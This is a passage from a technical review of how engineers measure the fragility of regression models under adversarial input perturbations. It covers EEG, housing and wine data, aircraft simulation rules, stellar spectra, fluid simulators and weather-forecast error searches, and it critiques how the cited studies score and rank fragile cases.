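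In the driving data, 15 people supplied about 1,000 recordings each, and the models predict a drowsiness index. In the other dataset, 17 people reacted to a visual signal in 465 to 843 trials each, and the models predict reaction time. The group trained ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Both use the strength of the recorded signal in two frequency bands. The group trained each model either on 90% of one person's recordings or on those of everyone except the person tested. The table gives the average length of the perturbations for the neural network, with $t=0.2$.

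| Training data | Predicted quantity | CW-R | IFGSM-R | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | drowsiness | 0.59 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| Same person | reaction time | 3.70 | 7.84 | 8.07 |
| Other people | drowsiness | 0.40 | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| Other people | reaction time | 0.53 | 2.31 | 2.40 |

Both algorithms succeeded in about 99% or more of cases, and random noise never did. A rise of 0.2 is large compared with the same-person network's average drowsiness prediction of 0.37.

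The random noise failed for a geometric reason. IFGSM-R changes no number by more than 0.03, so a perturbation of length 7.84 must spread over at least (7.84/0.03)² ≈ 68,000 numbers. The attacks must therefore alter the raw recording rather than the 128 or fewer band strengths that the models calculate from it. With so many numbers, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/260 of its length in the direction that most affects the model's output. The noise was therefore almost certain to fail, and its failure is little evidence of how the models handle structured disturbances such as a blink or a loose electrode.

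Meng and colleagues warn that an attacker could lower a drowsiness estimate and cause an accident, but their experiments only raise the estimates. On a curved model, like the wine model in the 2021 study, lowering a prediction may require a very different perturbation from raising it. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) deals with models built as sums of smaller functions. It calculates the largest rise and the largest fall in the prediction separately and requires both to stay within the tolerance.

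### A score for each case

The length of the smallest perturbation that violates the tolerance can serve as a fragility score, where lower scores mean more fragile cases. This length equals the budget at which the worst-case deviation first reaches the tolerance. Meng and colleagues publish only averages, but their search produced a length for nearly every recording, so they could have ranked those recordings by fragility by sorting the lengths.

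A search can overstate the score by missing a closer failure. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) explains that researchers often fix a budget instead because the exact minimum is hard to find. Dividing the tolerance by a Lipschitz constant gives a lower limit on the score. For the normalised power plant network and a tolerance of 0.03, this limit is 0.03/0.25 = 0.12, so if a search found a failure at 0.13, that case's score would be between 0.12 and 0.13.

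For linear classifiers, *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that the nearest wrong category has the smallest ratio of distance to speed, and need not be the category the classifier rates second most likely. In regression, the distance is the output change still needed to break the tolerance, and the speed is the length of the gradient. When measured from the original prediction, the distance is the same for every case. A linear model also has the same gradient for every case, so all its cases have the same ratio. Ranking cases by fragility is therefore informative only if the gradient's length differs between them.

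A case's fragility also depends on how common harmful perturbations are within the budget, not only on how close the nearest one is. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) measures how common they are and reports large differences between individual inputs. Under random sensor noise, a case with one close failure in a narrow direction may be safer than a case with many failures slightly further away.

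### Why slopes can give the wrong order

Suppose that changing one variable by $e$ moves the prediction for case A by $5e$ and the prediction for case B by $2e+20e^2$. The tolerance is 1. The slopes at the original cases are 5 and 2, so a linear approximation gives scores of 1/5 = 0.2 for A and 1/2 = 0.5 for B. A appears far more fragile. But B actually reaches the tolerance when

$$2e+20e^2=1,\qquad e=\frac{-2+\sqrt{84}}{40}=0.179,$$

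which is before A does.

| Budget | Deviation, case A | Deviation, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 2.40 |

The order reverses at a budget of 0.15, so A would fail first under any tolerance below 0.75. If only underestimates are dangerous, B never fails, because no change to the variable lowers its prediction by more than 0.05, while A still fails at 0.2. An engineer should run the real model on the perturbed cases and compare the rankings at several budgets before relying on any of them.

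### Altering some of the rows

In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) attack only part of a test set. They simulate sellers who misreport details to get a higher valuation, using data on 414 house sales with six variables and 4,898 wines with eleven. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and alter a tenth of those rows, about 8 houses and 98 wines. Each alteration is meant to push a linear model's prediction towards the true value plus two standard deviations.

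To keep the altered rows plausible, the study sets a minimum cosine similarity to the original, drawn at random between 0.8 and 1 for each row. Cosine similarity depends on the proportions between the values in a row but not on their overall size, so doubling every value leaves it at 1. The linear model, as written in the study, has no constant term, so doubling every value also doubles the prediction. A seller could raise a prediction from 0.4 to 0.6 by multiplying every value by 1.5, and the similarity would still be 1. The rule therefore doesn't limit the overall size of a change, and an engineer could not use it to compare the fragility of two houses.

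The test error is an average over altered and untouched rows. If the model is accurate and the attack fully succeeds, the attack increases the squared error of an altered row by about four times the variance of the true values, but increases the average by only 0.4 times that variance. Reporting the error separately for each group would show how badly the model performs on the altered rows.

Benfield and colleagues mainly aim to train a model that anticipates such sellers. The test error was lowest when the simulated seller could alter only one wine or two houses during training, with a similarity threshold of 0.95. As they allowed more altered rows, the error rose to about that of ordinary regression.

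They also use the altered training rows to judge which variables are vulnerable. They conclude that chlorides in the wine data, and longitude and the transaction variable in the housing data, are easy to exploit because they moved little. They call the distance to the nearest station resilient because it moved most. But a variable may also move little because it hardly affects the prediction. In the earlier worked example with slopes of 3, 4 and 12, the worst-case perturbation changed the third variable most because its slope was the steepest, so this measure would rank it as the most resilient of the three. A fairer test is to change each variable alone and record how far it must move to reach the target.

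Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) interpret such movements the opposite way in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. They suggest protecting the variables that an attack does change, which fits the worked example better.

### Moving a prediction towards a target

Arce and colleagues attack Bayesian models, which predict a probability distribution instead of a single number. The average of the distribution is the prediction, and its spread shows the model's uncertainty. The attacker picks a target for the average and looks for the perturbation within the budget that brings the average closest to it. The search follows the slope in small steps, like the optional refinement in the flight study. Here, though, the attacker estimates the average and its slope from sample models that fit the training data.

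Tests of linear models on three datasets used a target of twice the average training value. The table shows the root mean squared distance between the prediction and the target.

| Dataset | No attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Heating load of buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| California house values | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |

For a linear model with slopes $\mu$, the smallest perturbation that reaches a target $y^*$ has length

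$$\frac{|y^*-T(x)|}{\|\mu\|_2}.$$

The slopes are the same for every case, so this score ranks districts only by how far their predicted house values are from the target. Expensive districts near the target would seem fragile, even though a given perturbation moves every prediction by the same amount.

A targeted attack can also understate the worst case. On the housing data, the typical error relative to the true values rose from 0.80 to 2.31 at a budget of 0.2, but only to 2.37 at 0.5. The attack was designed only to reach the target, whereas a search for the largest deviation would have continued past it.

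Arce and colleagues describe the housing attack as a small manipulation, but whether it is small depends on how they scaled the variables. They print the values of only one wine, and these lie between 0.006 and 0.482, which suggests that they scaled each variable to run from 0 to 1 over its full range. If they did the same for housing, a change of 0.2 is a fifth of a variable's range, which can be many standard deviations if a few districts have extreme values. One attack on the printed wine lowers a variable from 0.006 to −0.075, which on this scale would be below the lowest value of any wine in the data.

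### Predicted uncertainty as a guide to fragile cases

High predictive uncertainty may not identify fragile cases. Part of the uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes, which a perturbation cannot change if the model treats the noise as constant. The rest comes from limited training data and grows as a case moves away from that data. With two uncorrelated variables and 1,000 training cases, a case would have to lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre before a Bayesian linear model's predictive variance quadrupled.

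The results of Arce and colleagues fit this. In simulations, their attacks could raise the uncertainty when the model had only 10 training cases, but were generally ineffective with a large sample. One exception was a large sample in which two variables had a correlation of about 0.98, so some combinations of values were almost unobserved. There, the attack raised the variance but also shifted the average.

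On the real data, the target was a distribution with twice the average and four times the variance of the original. Arce and colleagues measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For housing, it fell from 4.00 to 0.82 at a budget of 0.2. If an attack moved the average of a bell-shaped distribution exactly to the target and left the variance alone, the mismatch would be

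$$\tfrac12\ln\tfrac14+\tfrac42-\tfrac12=0.81.$$

The housing attack therefore probably changed the prediction but barely changed the uncertainty. Their small neural network for wine quality provides better evidence that an attack can change both. At a budget of 0.7, the attack noticeably widened the predicted distribution for one wine and raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from nearly zero to over 0.9.

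This matters most when a running system uses a filter to accept only confident predictions. Arce and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, mixed in pictures of letters, and kept the pictures with the lowest estimated uncertainty. Without an attack, the filter kept mostly digits and accuracy was high. Attacking the uncertainty estimates sharply reduced accuracy, however strict the filter was.

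An engineer who ranks unperturbed test cases avoids that problem, but the model's uncertainty estimate is still a poor substitute for a fragility score. A linear model's uncertainty varies from case to case even though its slopes are the same everywhere. A model with plenty of data around a real threshold can have low uncertainty there even though its predictions change sharply with small changes in the inputs.

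Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tested the idea on image classifiers, scoring each picture by the smallest perturbation that changes its category. They also trained small networks on the internal calculations of three classifiers to detect which pictures would be fragile or robust on a fourth. For pictures in the CIFAR-100 dataset that were robust on all four classifiers, these networks reached an F1 (a detection score with a maximum of 1) of 0.565, while the classifiers' own confidence reached at most 0.074. For fragile pictures, the networks reached 0.831 and confidence reached 0.827. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) had already found many pictures that a network classified correctly and confidently but got wrong after small shifts and rotations.

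### Do other models find the same cases fragile?

A case that is fragile on every model is probably fragile because of the data or the quantity being predicted, while fragility on only one model may be an accident of training. Raina and Gales's F1 scores put an upper limit on how common single-model fragility was. They report the best F1 over all thresholds, which cannot be lower than the F1 of a detector that flags every picture. That detector's F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of fragile pictures. Their lowest scores for pictures that were fragile on the fourth classifier alone were 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.018 on CIFAR-100, so at most about 0.3% and 0.9% of the pictures, respectively, were of this kind. The definition is strict, though, because all three other classifiers had to withstand the attack.

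They also report rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 between different attack methods on the same classifier. A quick search can therefore give nearly the same ranking as a slower one, but these correlations don't measure whether different models agree. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the same definitions to text.

The 2020 study of shifts and rotations compared models directly. It scored each picture by the share of its altered versions that a network classified correctly. Between any two networks, this score differed by less than 0.2 for 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and for 76% and 81% in two other datasets. Some of this agreement comes from pictures that are easy for every network, since 58% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures scored at least 0.75.

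More recent work gives reason for caution even when comparing copies of one design. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The networks' accuracy on handwritten digits had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then tried to prove, for the same 100 pictures, that no perturbation within a small budget could change the category. The success rate averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. Each proof had a five-minute limit, so some of the variation may reflect how hard a network is to analyse.

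Le and Cao count the stable pictures but do not check whether the same ones are stable across copies. They also split the pictures into two halves. On the digits, copies that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. This suggests that some copies are more stable overall, which could leave the order of the pictures unchanged. On photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so a copy's advantage depended heavily on the pictures tested.

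The evidence for regression is less direct. In the EEG study, perturbations designed for the neural network also raised the predictions of ridge regression, and vice versa, though less strongly. For one wine, Arce and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a network of a different design worked almost as well as those computed on the attacked network. However, two models can respond to the same perturbation and still rank the cases differently. In the EEG study, the average perturbation needed for reaction times was 3.70 for networks trained on the same person and 0.53 for networks trained on others. Unless the group scaled the recordings differently for the two kinds of network, the score depends heavily on the model as well as the case.

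None of these studies measures whether retrained regression models rank cases by fragility in the same order. An engineer can check this by training several copies, computing every case's fragility score on each, and calculating the rank correlations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses a similar check on classifiers, with four retrained copies for each attacked network. Cases that are fragile on most copies are the best place to look for a physical cause or a gap in the data. To approve one model, the engineer needs the scores from that model, because a fault unique to it can still cause an accident.

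### Choosing which cases to examine

How an engineer selects cases limits what the results can show. Suppose the engineer attacks the 50 cases with the steepest slopes in a test set of 1,000 and breaks the tolerance in 30. At least 3% of the test set is then fragile. The 60% failure rate does not apply to the other 950 cases, which probably include flatter ones but may also include cases like B in the worked example.

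Choosing cases by their stakes avoids some of this difficulty. If the engineer attacks every flight due to land in a busy period, the results cover that whole group, within the limits of the search, but not flights in quieter periods. Cases chosen by hand, such as a flight that went wrong, can disprove a claim that the model never fails and can help explain how it fails, but estimating how often it fails requires a random sample.

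For training, by contrast, a biased selection can be useful. In 2023, Raina and Gales found that attacking only the 40% of pictures that their detector ranked as most fragile made a classifier about as robust as attacking many more. An engineer who retrains a model on its most fragile cases should still judge the result on other cases. The 50 cases that score worst on one copy of the model do so partly by chance, so their average score would probably improve on any new copy, even if the retraining had no effect on fragility.

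## Aircraft systems and stellar spectra: telling a wrong response from a correct one

A case can also look fragile because the real quantity changes quickly there. Suppose a quantity rises by 10 for every unit of one input variable, and two models both correctly predict its present value of 50. The steep model has a slope of 10 and the flat model has a slope of 1. If the variable rises by 0.5, the correct answer becomes 55.

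| Model | New prediction | Fooling error | Distance from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep (slope 10) | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| Flat (slope 1) | 50.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With a tolerance of 2, a test of the fooling error rejects the steep model, whose predictions are exactly right, and accepts the flat one. The fooling error measures sensitivity, or how far the prediction moves, while the last column measures error, or how far the prediction ends up from the truth. It is similarly unclear whether the heat exchanger models responded wrongly to the inlet velocity attacks, because a correct model would have responded too.

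For small changes, a short formula connects the two. Let $m$ be the model's slopes, $g$ the true slopes and $b$ the model's error before the change. A perturbation $e$ moves the prediction by $m\cdot e$ and leaves an error of

$$b+(m-g)\cdot e.$$

Sensitivity depends only on $m$, but the added error depends on $m-g$. Under an l2 budget $\delta$, the largest error is $|b|+\delta\,\|m-g\|_2$. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) defines robustness by this difference, so a model counts as robust if its output changes along with the true output.

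The choice also affects which perturbation a search finds. Suppose the true slopes in two variables are (10, 0), the model's are (10, 3), and the model starts out correct. With an l2 budget of 0.1, a search for the largest fooling error (the change in the model's output) mostly changes the first variable, where the model's slope is right, and produces an error of only 0.09. A search for the largest error changes only the second variable and produces an error of 0.3. An engineer who first finds the largest change in output and then checks the correct answer can therefore miss most of the fault.

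### Aircraft systems: testing the direction of a response

Engineers often know the signs of the true slopes but rarely their values. Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022) used this knowledge in *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* to test two models built from the manufacturer Bombardier's flight data. One predicts the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) from airspeed, weight and the positions of the slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces that add lift at low speed. The other uses eight variables to predict the temperature at two points on the wing's front edge, which a hot-air system keeps free of ice.

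A wing produces lift by pushing air downwards. For the same lift, a faster aircraft needs to deflect the air less, and a heavier one needs to deflect it more. The angle of attack should therefore fall if speed rises, weight falls, and the slats and flaps extend. The predicted wing temperature should rise with warmer outside air or a hotter air supply, and it should fall with higher airspeed while the system is on.

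Each rule becomes a directional test. If the output should rise, the deviation is $T(x)-T(x')$, the amount by which the prediction fell instead. If it should fall, the deviation is $T(x')-T(x)$. Each model also has an invariance test, in which changes no larger than the measurement tolerance should leave the prediction almost unchanged. A changed flight violates a rule when the deviation exceeds a tolerance that experts set. Early versions had no such tolerance and reported many trivial deviations.

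For each flight and rule, the search may change the variables named in the rule, but only in the specified directions and within their operating ranges. All other variables stay within measurement tolerance. The aircraft must also be able to make the changed flight, so the altitude has to fit the speed and outside temperature. A directional test therefore allows large changes from the original flight.

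The main search method, particle swarm optimisation, moves a population of candidate flights around this region. Each candidate moves partly towards the best point it has visited and partly towards the best point any candidate has visited. Ben Braiek and colleagues compared this method with random sampling and with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best candidates.

They had 1,338 flights for the angle of attack but only 90 for the wing temperature, because a pilot may have to hold steady conditions for tens of minutes to record a wing-temperature flight. They trained each network on nine tenths of the flights and searched for violations near the rest, repeating this for ten different splits. The table gives the average number of distinct violations among about 100,000 candidates.

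| Search | Angle of attack | Wing temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 2,828 | 400 |
| Random sampling | 340 | 9 |
| Genetic algorithm | 209 | 12 |

Each split held out about 134 flights for the angle of attack and 9 for the wing temperature, so the swarm found roughly 21 and 44 violations per flight. The counts don't show how many flights had violations. A few badly modelled flights could account for most of the total, because the swarm tends to return to places where it has already succeeded. For the wing temperature, 82% of the violations it produced were duplicates, which the group discarded. Random sampling gives a better idea of how common violations are. About 31% of its candidates for the angle of attack were flights that the aircraft could make, so about 1% of those broke a rule.

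The angle-of-attack model withstood the invariance tests, and its failures were split almost equally between cases where the output should have risen and cases where it should have fallen. The wing temperature model failed many invariance tests because input changes within measurement tolerance moved its predictions too far. Ben Braiek and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the system and the small number of flights.

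### What retraining on the violations achieved

The group then retrained both networks with a penalty for each violation. In the directional tests, the penalty was the square of the amount by which the deviation exceeded the tolerance. The errors below are root mean squared errors on held-out flights, with a separate error for each of the two wing temperature sensors.

| Model | Search that supplied the violations | Violations before | Violations after | Error before | Error after |
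|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Particle swarm | 39,551 | 5,747 | 0.50° | 1.00° |
| Angle of attack | Random sampling | 5,267 | 1,012 | 0.50° | 0.50° |
| Angle of attack | Genetic algorithm | 2,850 | 636 | 0.50° | 0.44° |
| Wing temperature | Particle swarm | 20,545 | 18 | 4.1 and 7.5 °C | 4.4 and 6.8 °C |
| Wing temperature | Random sampling | 509 | 0 | 4.1 and 7.5 °C | 4.7 and 7.9 °C |
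| Wing temperature | Genetic algorithm | 459 | 4 | 4.1 and 7.5 °C | 4.0 and 7.2 °C |

The group obtained the post-retraining counts by rechecking violations it had already found around held-out flights. A new search against the retrained network might find others, so the true improvement may be smaller than the 78% to 100% in the table.

The rules also permit a model that predicts the same angle of attack for every flight, because its deviation, and therefore its penalty, is always zero. Retraining can therefore remove violations by making the network respond less to every input. This would fit the result for the particle swarm, where violations fell by 85% and the error doubled, but Ben Braiek and colleagues don't report how the slopes changed. They attribute the result to the number and quality of the violations that each search supplied. Their industrial partners argue that a model with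 an error of 1° that follows the physics can be more useful than one with an error of 0.5° that does not. This argument is reasonable only if the retrained model still responds by about the right amount.

The engineers also knew exactly how the wing temperature should respond in some cases. If the outside air and the supply air both warm by the same amount, up to 10 degrees, the wing should warm by that amount too. If the hot air has no pressure, the wing should be at the temperature of the outside air. The group used these relations to create extra training data. Tests based on them would also detect a model that responds too weakly.

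A Bombardier engineer for each system tried the method and commented on it. They saw it as a large-scale version of the what-if questions they already ask of a model, but warned that the rules become hard to state for more complex systems, where large or combined changes can have effects beyond the simple trend. The group had already left slats and flaps out of the wing temperature rules because their effect depends on where the sensor is. The rules also don't cover changes that have opposing effects, such as an aircraft that is both faster and heavier.

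### Stellar spectra: changes that should not matter

In astronomy, a regression model can estimate a star's temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition from its spectrum, the brightness of its light at each wavelength. A New York University project, in which Soledad Villar and David Hogg mentored four students, attacked three such models. When the project began, Hogg wrote on his research blog, in *finding adversarial examples* (2019), that researchers usually recognise a successful attack on an image by looking at it. For spectra, he wanted a rule that identifies changes with no physical meaning. Two ideas were to use the spectrograph's limited bandwidth and to use the continuum, the smooth parts of a spectrum between its lines.

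Almost three months later, he proposed three criteria in *my definition of an adversarial attack* (2019). The change to the input must have a small, fixed l2 length. It must be orthogonal to the gradient expected from physics, so it should have almost no effect on the prediction. Yet it must move the prediction much further than a change of the same length along the expected gradient would.

The steep model is correct and passes this test because it doesn't respond to irrelevant changes. If the true slopes are (10, 0), a model with slopes of (10, 30) fails, since the irrelevant second variable moves its prediction three times as far as the relevant one. But a model with slopes of (10, 3) passes even though it wrongly responds to the second variable, and a model with slopes of (1, 0) passes even though it responds far too weakly to the first. The criteria therefore detect only large responses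 to irrelevant variables. They also require an expected gradient that doesn't come from the model under test. Hogg notes that such a gradient is available for stellar spectra but not for every regression problem.

Huang, Martin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy*, a poster on work submitted to a 2020 conference, give the results for 1,000 spectra from the APOGEE survey. Their attack takes one step, moving every pixel of the spectrum by the same amount in whichever direction raises the error. They then compute the sensitivity quotient:

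$$\text{SQ}=\frac{\text{root mean squared error under attack}}{\text{root mean squared error under random changes}}.$$

At a step size of 0.01, the quotient was 6.92 for a linear model, 6.93 for the neural network AstroNN and 4.50 for The Cannon. The Cannon is a generative model, which describes how a star's properties produce its spectrum, while the other two predict the properties directly from the spectrum. Huang and colleagues suggest that generative models may be more robust because they follow the direction of cause and effect.

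The quotient is weak evidence for this. Take a linear model with one output, and suppose the random changes also move every pixel by the full step, up or down. Measured from the original prediction, the quotient is then

$$\frac{\sum_i|m_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}},$$

which is the square root of the effective perturbation dimension from the heat exchanger study. Like that measure, it does not depend on steepness, so the steep and flat models both have a quotient of 1. It shows how much more harm a targeted change does than an untargeted one. It does not show how far predictions move, or whether they should. If the formula holds roughly for all three models, The Cannon's lower value means that it depends on the equivalent of about 20 equally important pixels, compared with 48 for the others. Huang and colleagues themselves write that their attacks were much less successful than known attacks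 on images, and that they don't consider the question settled.

Huang and colleagues' plots for individual stars come closer to separating sensitivity from error. Each plot shows one star's true properties and the predictions before the attack, after it, after random changes, and after changes based on a physical model. If the attack moves a prediction far beyond those for the physical changes, the regression model is probably responding to something that has no physical meaning. But Huang and colleagues don't explain how they computed the physical changes, and they show a different star for each regression model, so readers can't compare the models on the same star.

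By September 2020, Huang had compared the gradients that different methods had learned. According to Hogg's post *attacks efficiency* (2020), they differed greatly from one another and from those of physical models of stellar atmospheres. This is the comparison of $m$ with $g$ that the error formula requires, though the post gives no figures. In *What's an adversarial attack against a regression?* (2019), Hogg had also been confident that changing a single pixel would be enough to attack the standard regressions in astronomy. He called this a conjecture, and the students left it for future work.

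### Running the simulator on the changed input

With a simulator, an engineer can compute the correct answer for any changed input the simulator accepts. Sun compared three searches on a model of Burgers' equation, each designed to maximize the distance between the model's output and a different reference output. For all three, the table gives the distance between the model's output and the simulator's answer for the changed input, averaged over 50 cases.

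| Budget | Search measured from the original prediction | Search measured from the original true value | Search measured from the correct answer for the changed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.279 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |

Increasing the budget eightfold did not help the searches with a fixed reference find larger errors. Sun's explanation is that a model and a simulator can be steepest in the same directions, like the first variable in the example with slopes of (10, 3). A search for large movements follows those directions, where the two move together.

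The same reasoning applies to training. When Sun added random changes to the inputs in the Burgers data but kept the original answers, an attack raised the retrained model's loss by 0.043, compared with 0.009 for the model trained without these changes. Recomputing the answers for the changed inputs reduced the increase to 0.008, and training on attacks that used the simulator reduced it to 0.003. Whether keeping the original answers does harm depends on the problem, since it did not have this effect in a model of fluid seeping through a porous material.

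Sun's search uses the simulator's gradients as well as its outputs, so it needs a differentiable simulator and enough memory to store the intermediate states of every run. Sun names this memory use as the main limitation. For a two-dimensional fluid, it limited training to six rounds.

Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, avoid most of this computation in three-dimensional turbulence. Their model predicts the flow one short step ahead and takes its own prediction as the next input. They attack the model without running the simulator, then run the simulator once from each state they select. They also measure the factor by which one step multiplies a small disturbance.

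| Disturbance | Simulator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |
| The model's own typical error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Random fine-grained noise | 0.417 | 1.04 |

The model's response to noise is a real counterpart of the flat model's. It multiplies the disturbance by a harmless-looking 1.04, when viscosity would have removed more than half of it. In its worst direction, by contrast, the model magnifies a disturbance that the real flow would barely change.

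Dai and colleagues retrained the model on 242 states, each paired with the simulator's true continuation. Some states came from attacks, and others came from the model's own predictions or from disturbances of the training data. The retrained model ran for a median of 721 steps before its energy left the physical range or its output froze, compared with 21 steps originally. Adding about the same number of ordinary simulated frames instead raised the median to only 47 steps, so the choice of states mattered far more than the amount of data. The worst factor fell to 1.01, but the response to noise stayed wrong.

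They also tried a search that maximised the model's error with the simulator inside the loop. Training on the results gave 45 steps, compared with 76 for training on the combined results of three attacks that used only the model. This is consistent with Sun's table, which measures how much error a search finds, because the perturbation with the largest error isn't necessarily the most useful one to train on.

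Roy and colleagues argue that for well-behaved equations the simulator's answer hardly moves, because the solution depends continuously on the data. If so, nearly all of the fooling error would be real error. But continuous dependence only requires the response to shrink to zero along with the perturbation, so the correct response can still be ten times as large as the perturbation. In the turbulence simulations, two flows that started 0.1% apart had a correlation below 0.5 after ten turnover times (one turnover time is how long the largest eddies take to turn over), so a model that kept the two flows together would be wrong.

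### Cost and blind spots

| Source of the correct answer | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the simulator again | computing time for every changed case, and much more if the search needs the simulator's slopes | faults in the simulator itself |
| A known direction | experts' time, then only runs of the model | responses of the wrong size, and changes with opposing effects |
| An exact relation or conservation law | experts' time, then only runs of the model | wrong answers that still satisfy the law |
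| A new measurement | a flight, an experiment or telescope time | changes that nobody can produce, and errors that the instrument repeats |

A simulator's answer is only as accurate as its physics, and some changed inputs have no answer. Dai and colleagues had to adjust the states they selected before the simulator could start from them. Testing several models on the same changed inputs can save computing time, and *StablePDENet* does this with three. But its search targets only one of them, so the test may miss the weaknesses of the other two.

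Conservation laws can be weak tests. When Dai and colleagues corrected every output of their original model so that the flow was incompressible, the model failed at step 14 instead of step 13. In the porous-material problem, Sun searched for the largest violation of the governing equation. The true error this search found stayed at about 0.025 at every budget, while the search that used the simulator reached 0.077.

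A new measurement is the only source that doesn't depend on a theory of the system, but it may repeat the instrument's faults. *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics* (2022) compares an unrestricted attack with a pattern that imitates an unknown instrument fault of similar size. The attack shifted the model's predicted distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.05 on average, and the imitated fault by 0.98. Observing the same object again with the same instrument would not reveal such a fault. The correct answer is still the one for the original object, as with a wrongly recorded flight distance.

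An engineer can combine these sources by first checking every case against the known directions, which only requires running the model. The engineer can then save the simulator for cases that pass but whose predictions change suspiciously much or hardly at all. Sun similarly suggests selecting candidates with coarser simulators that need less computation and occasionally checking them with the full simulator. This approach suits weather forecasting well because physical models can start from the same changed conditions as the learned ones.

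## Weather forecasts: probing a single prediction

Every weather forecast starts from an initial condition, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that always contains errors. Long before learned models existed, meteorologists used physical models to search for the initial error that would most change a particular forecast. In this setting, a case is one forecast, and its input variables are the temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at every grid point.

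### The most damaging initial error

Mu and colleagues called this error the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP), where "optimal" means most damaging. According to *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability* (2014), they introduced it to study a very simple model of the atmosphere and ocean. *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025) applies it to a typhoon model that combines physical equations with the learned model FuXi. In the notation of the earlier sections, the problem is

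$$\max_e\ d^{\top}C_t\,d\quad\text{subject to}\quad e^{\top}C_0\,e\le\beta,\qquad d=T(x+e)-T(x).$$

Here $d$ is the change in the forecast, and the matrix $C_t$ sets which parts of that change count, such as the wind where the typhoon should arrive. The matrix $C_0$ sets how much of the budget each kind of initial error uses, so one budget can cover errors in both temperature and wind. The reference output is the original forecast, so the maximised quantity is the square of a weighted fooling error.

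Meteorologists had already solved a linear version of this problem, in which a linear approximation replaces the model and the worst initial error is the leading singular vector of the Jacobian. Gupta and colleagues used the same solution for l2 budgets and l2 deviations. Forecasting centres use singular vectors to build ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different initial conditions. The spread of these forecasts indicates the uncertainty. A CNOP search runs the full model instead of the linear approximation, so it can find errors that grow slowly at first and faster later.

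An ensemble needs several different errors, so *A Synergistic Approach* (2026) uses orthogonal CNOPs for tropical cyclones. The first is the worst error overall, and each later one is the worst error orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

### Choosing where to observe

A worst-case perturbation of the initial condition also shows where an extra measurement is likely to help most, because an error would damage the forecast most where the perturbation is large. Meteorologists call taking measurements in these places targeted observation, and they often do it by dropping instruments from aircraft.

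Suppose a wind forecast changes by 3 m/s for each degree of temperature error in region A and by 4 m/s in region B. Typical errors are 2 degrees in A, which has few weather stations, and 1 degree in B (invented figures). If the budget measures each error in units of its typical size and equals 1, the worst case under a linear approximation is

$$\sqrt{(3\times2)^2+(4\times1)^2}=7.2\ \text{m/s}.$$

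Halving the typical error in A lowers this to 5.0 m/s, while halving the error in B lowers it only to 6.3 m/s. The aircraft should therefore fly to A, even though the forecast is more sensitive to B. The choice depends on $C_0$ as well as on the model's slopes, and an engineer who gave both regions the same budget would have wrongly chosen B.

A worst case is only a possible error, so if the estimate for region A happens to be accurate on the day, the flight will hardly change the forecast. *Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation* (2026) cites a 2016 review which found that targeted observations can help. The benefit depends strongly on the accuracy measure, the observing platform, the forecasting model, the system that feeds observations into it, and the cases chosen.

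### Storm Xynthia: checking the slopes against physics

The slopes of a physical model usually come from an adjoint, a linearised version of the model that works backwards from the forecast to the initial condition. Adjoints are hard to write, and the linear approximation usually fails after a few days. Backpropagation computes the slopes of a learned model within minutes on a single processor. These slopes are useful for planning flights only if they reflect how the atmosphere behaves.

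Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, tested a learned model called SFNO on Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. They computed how each part of the initial condition affected the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later, and compared the resulting maps with those an earlier study had obtained from the adjoint of a physical model.

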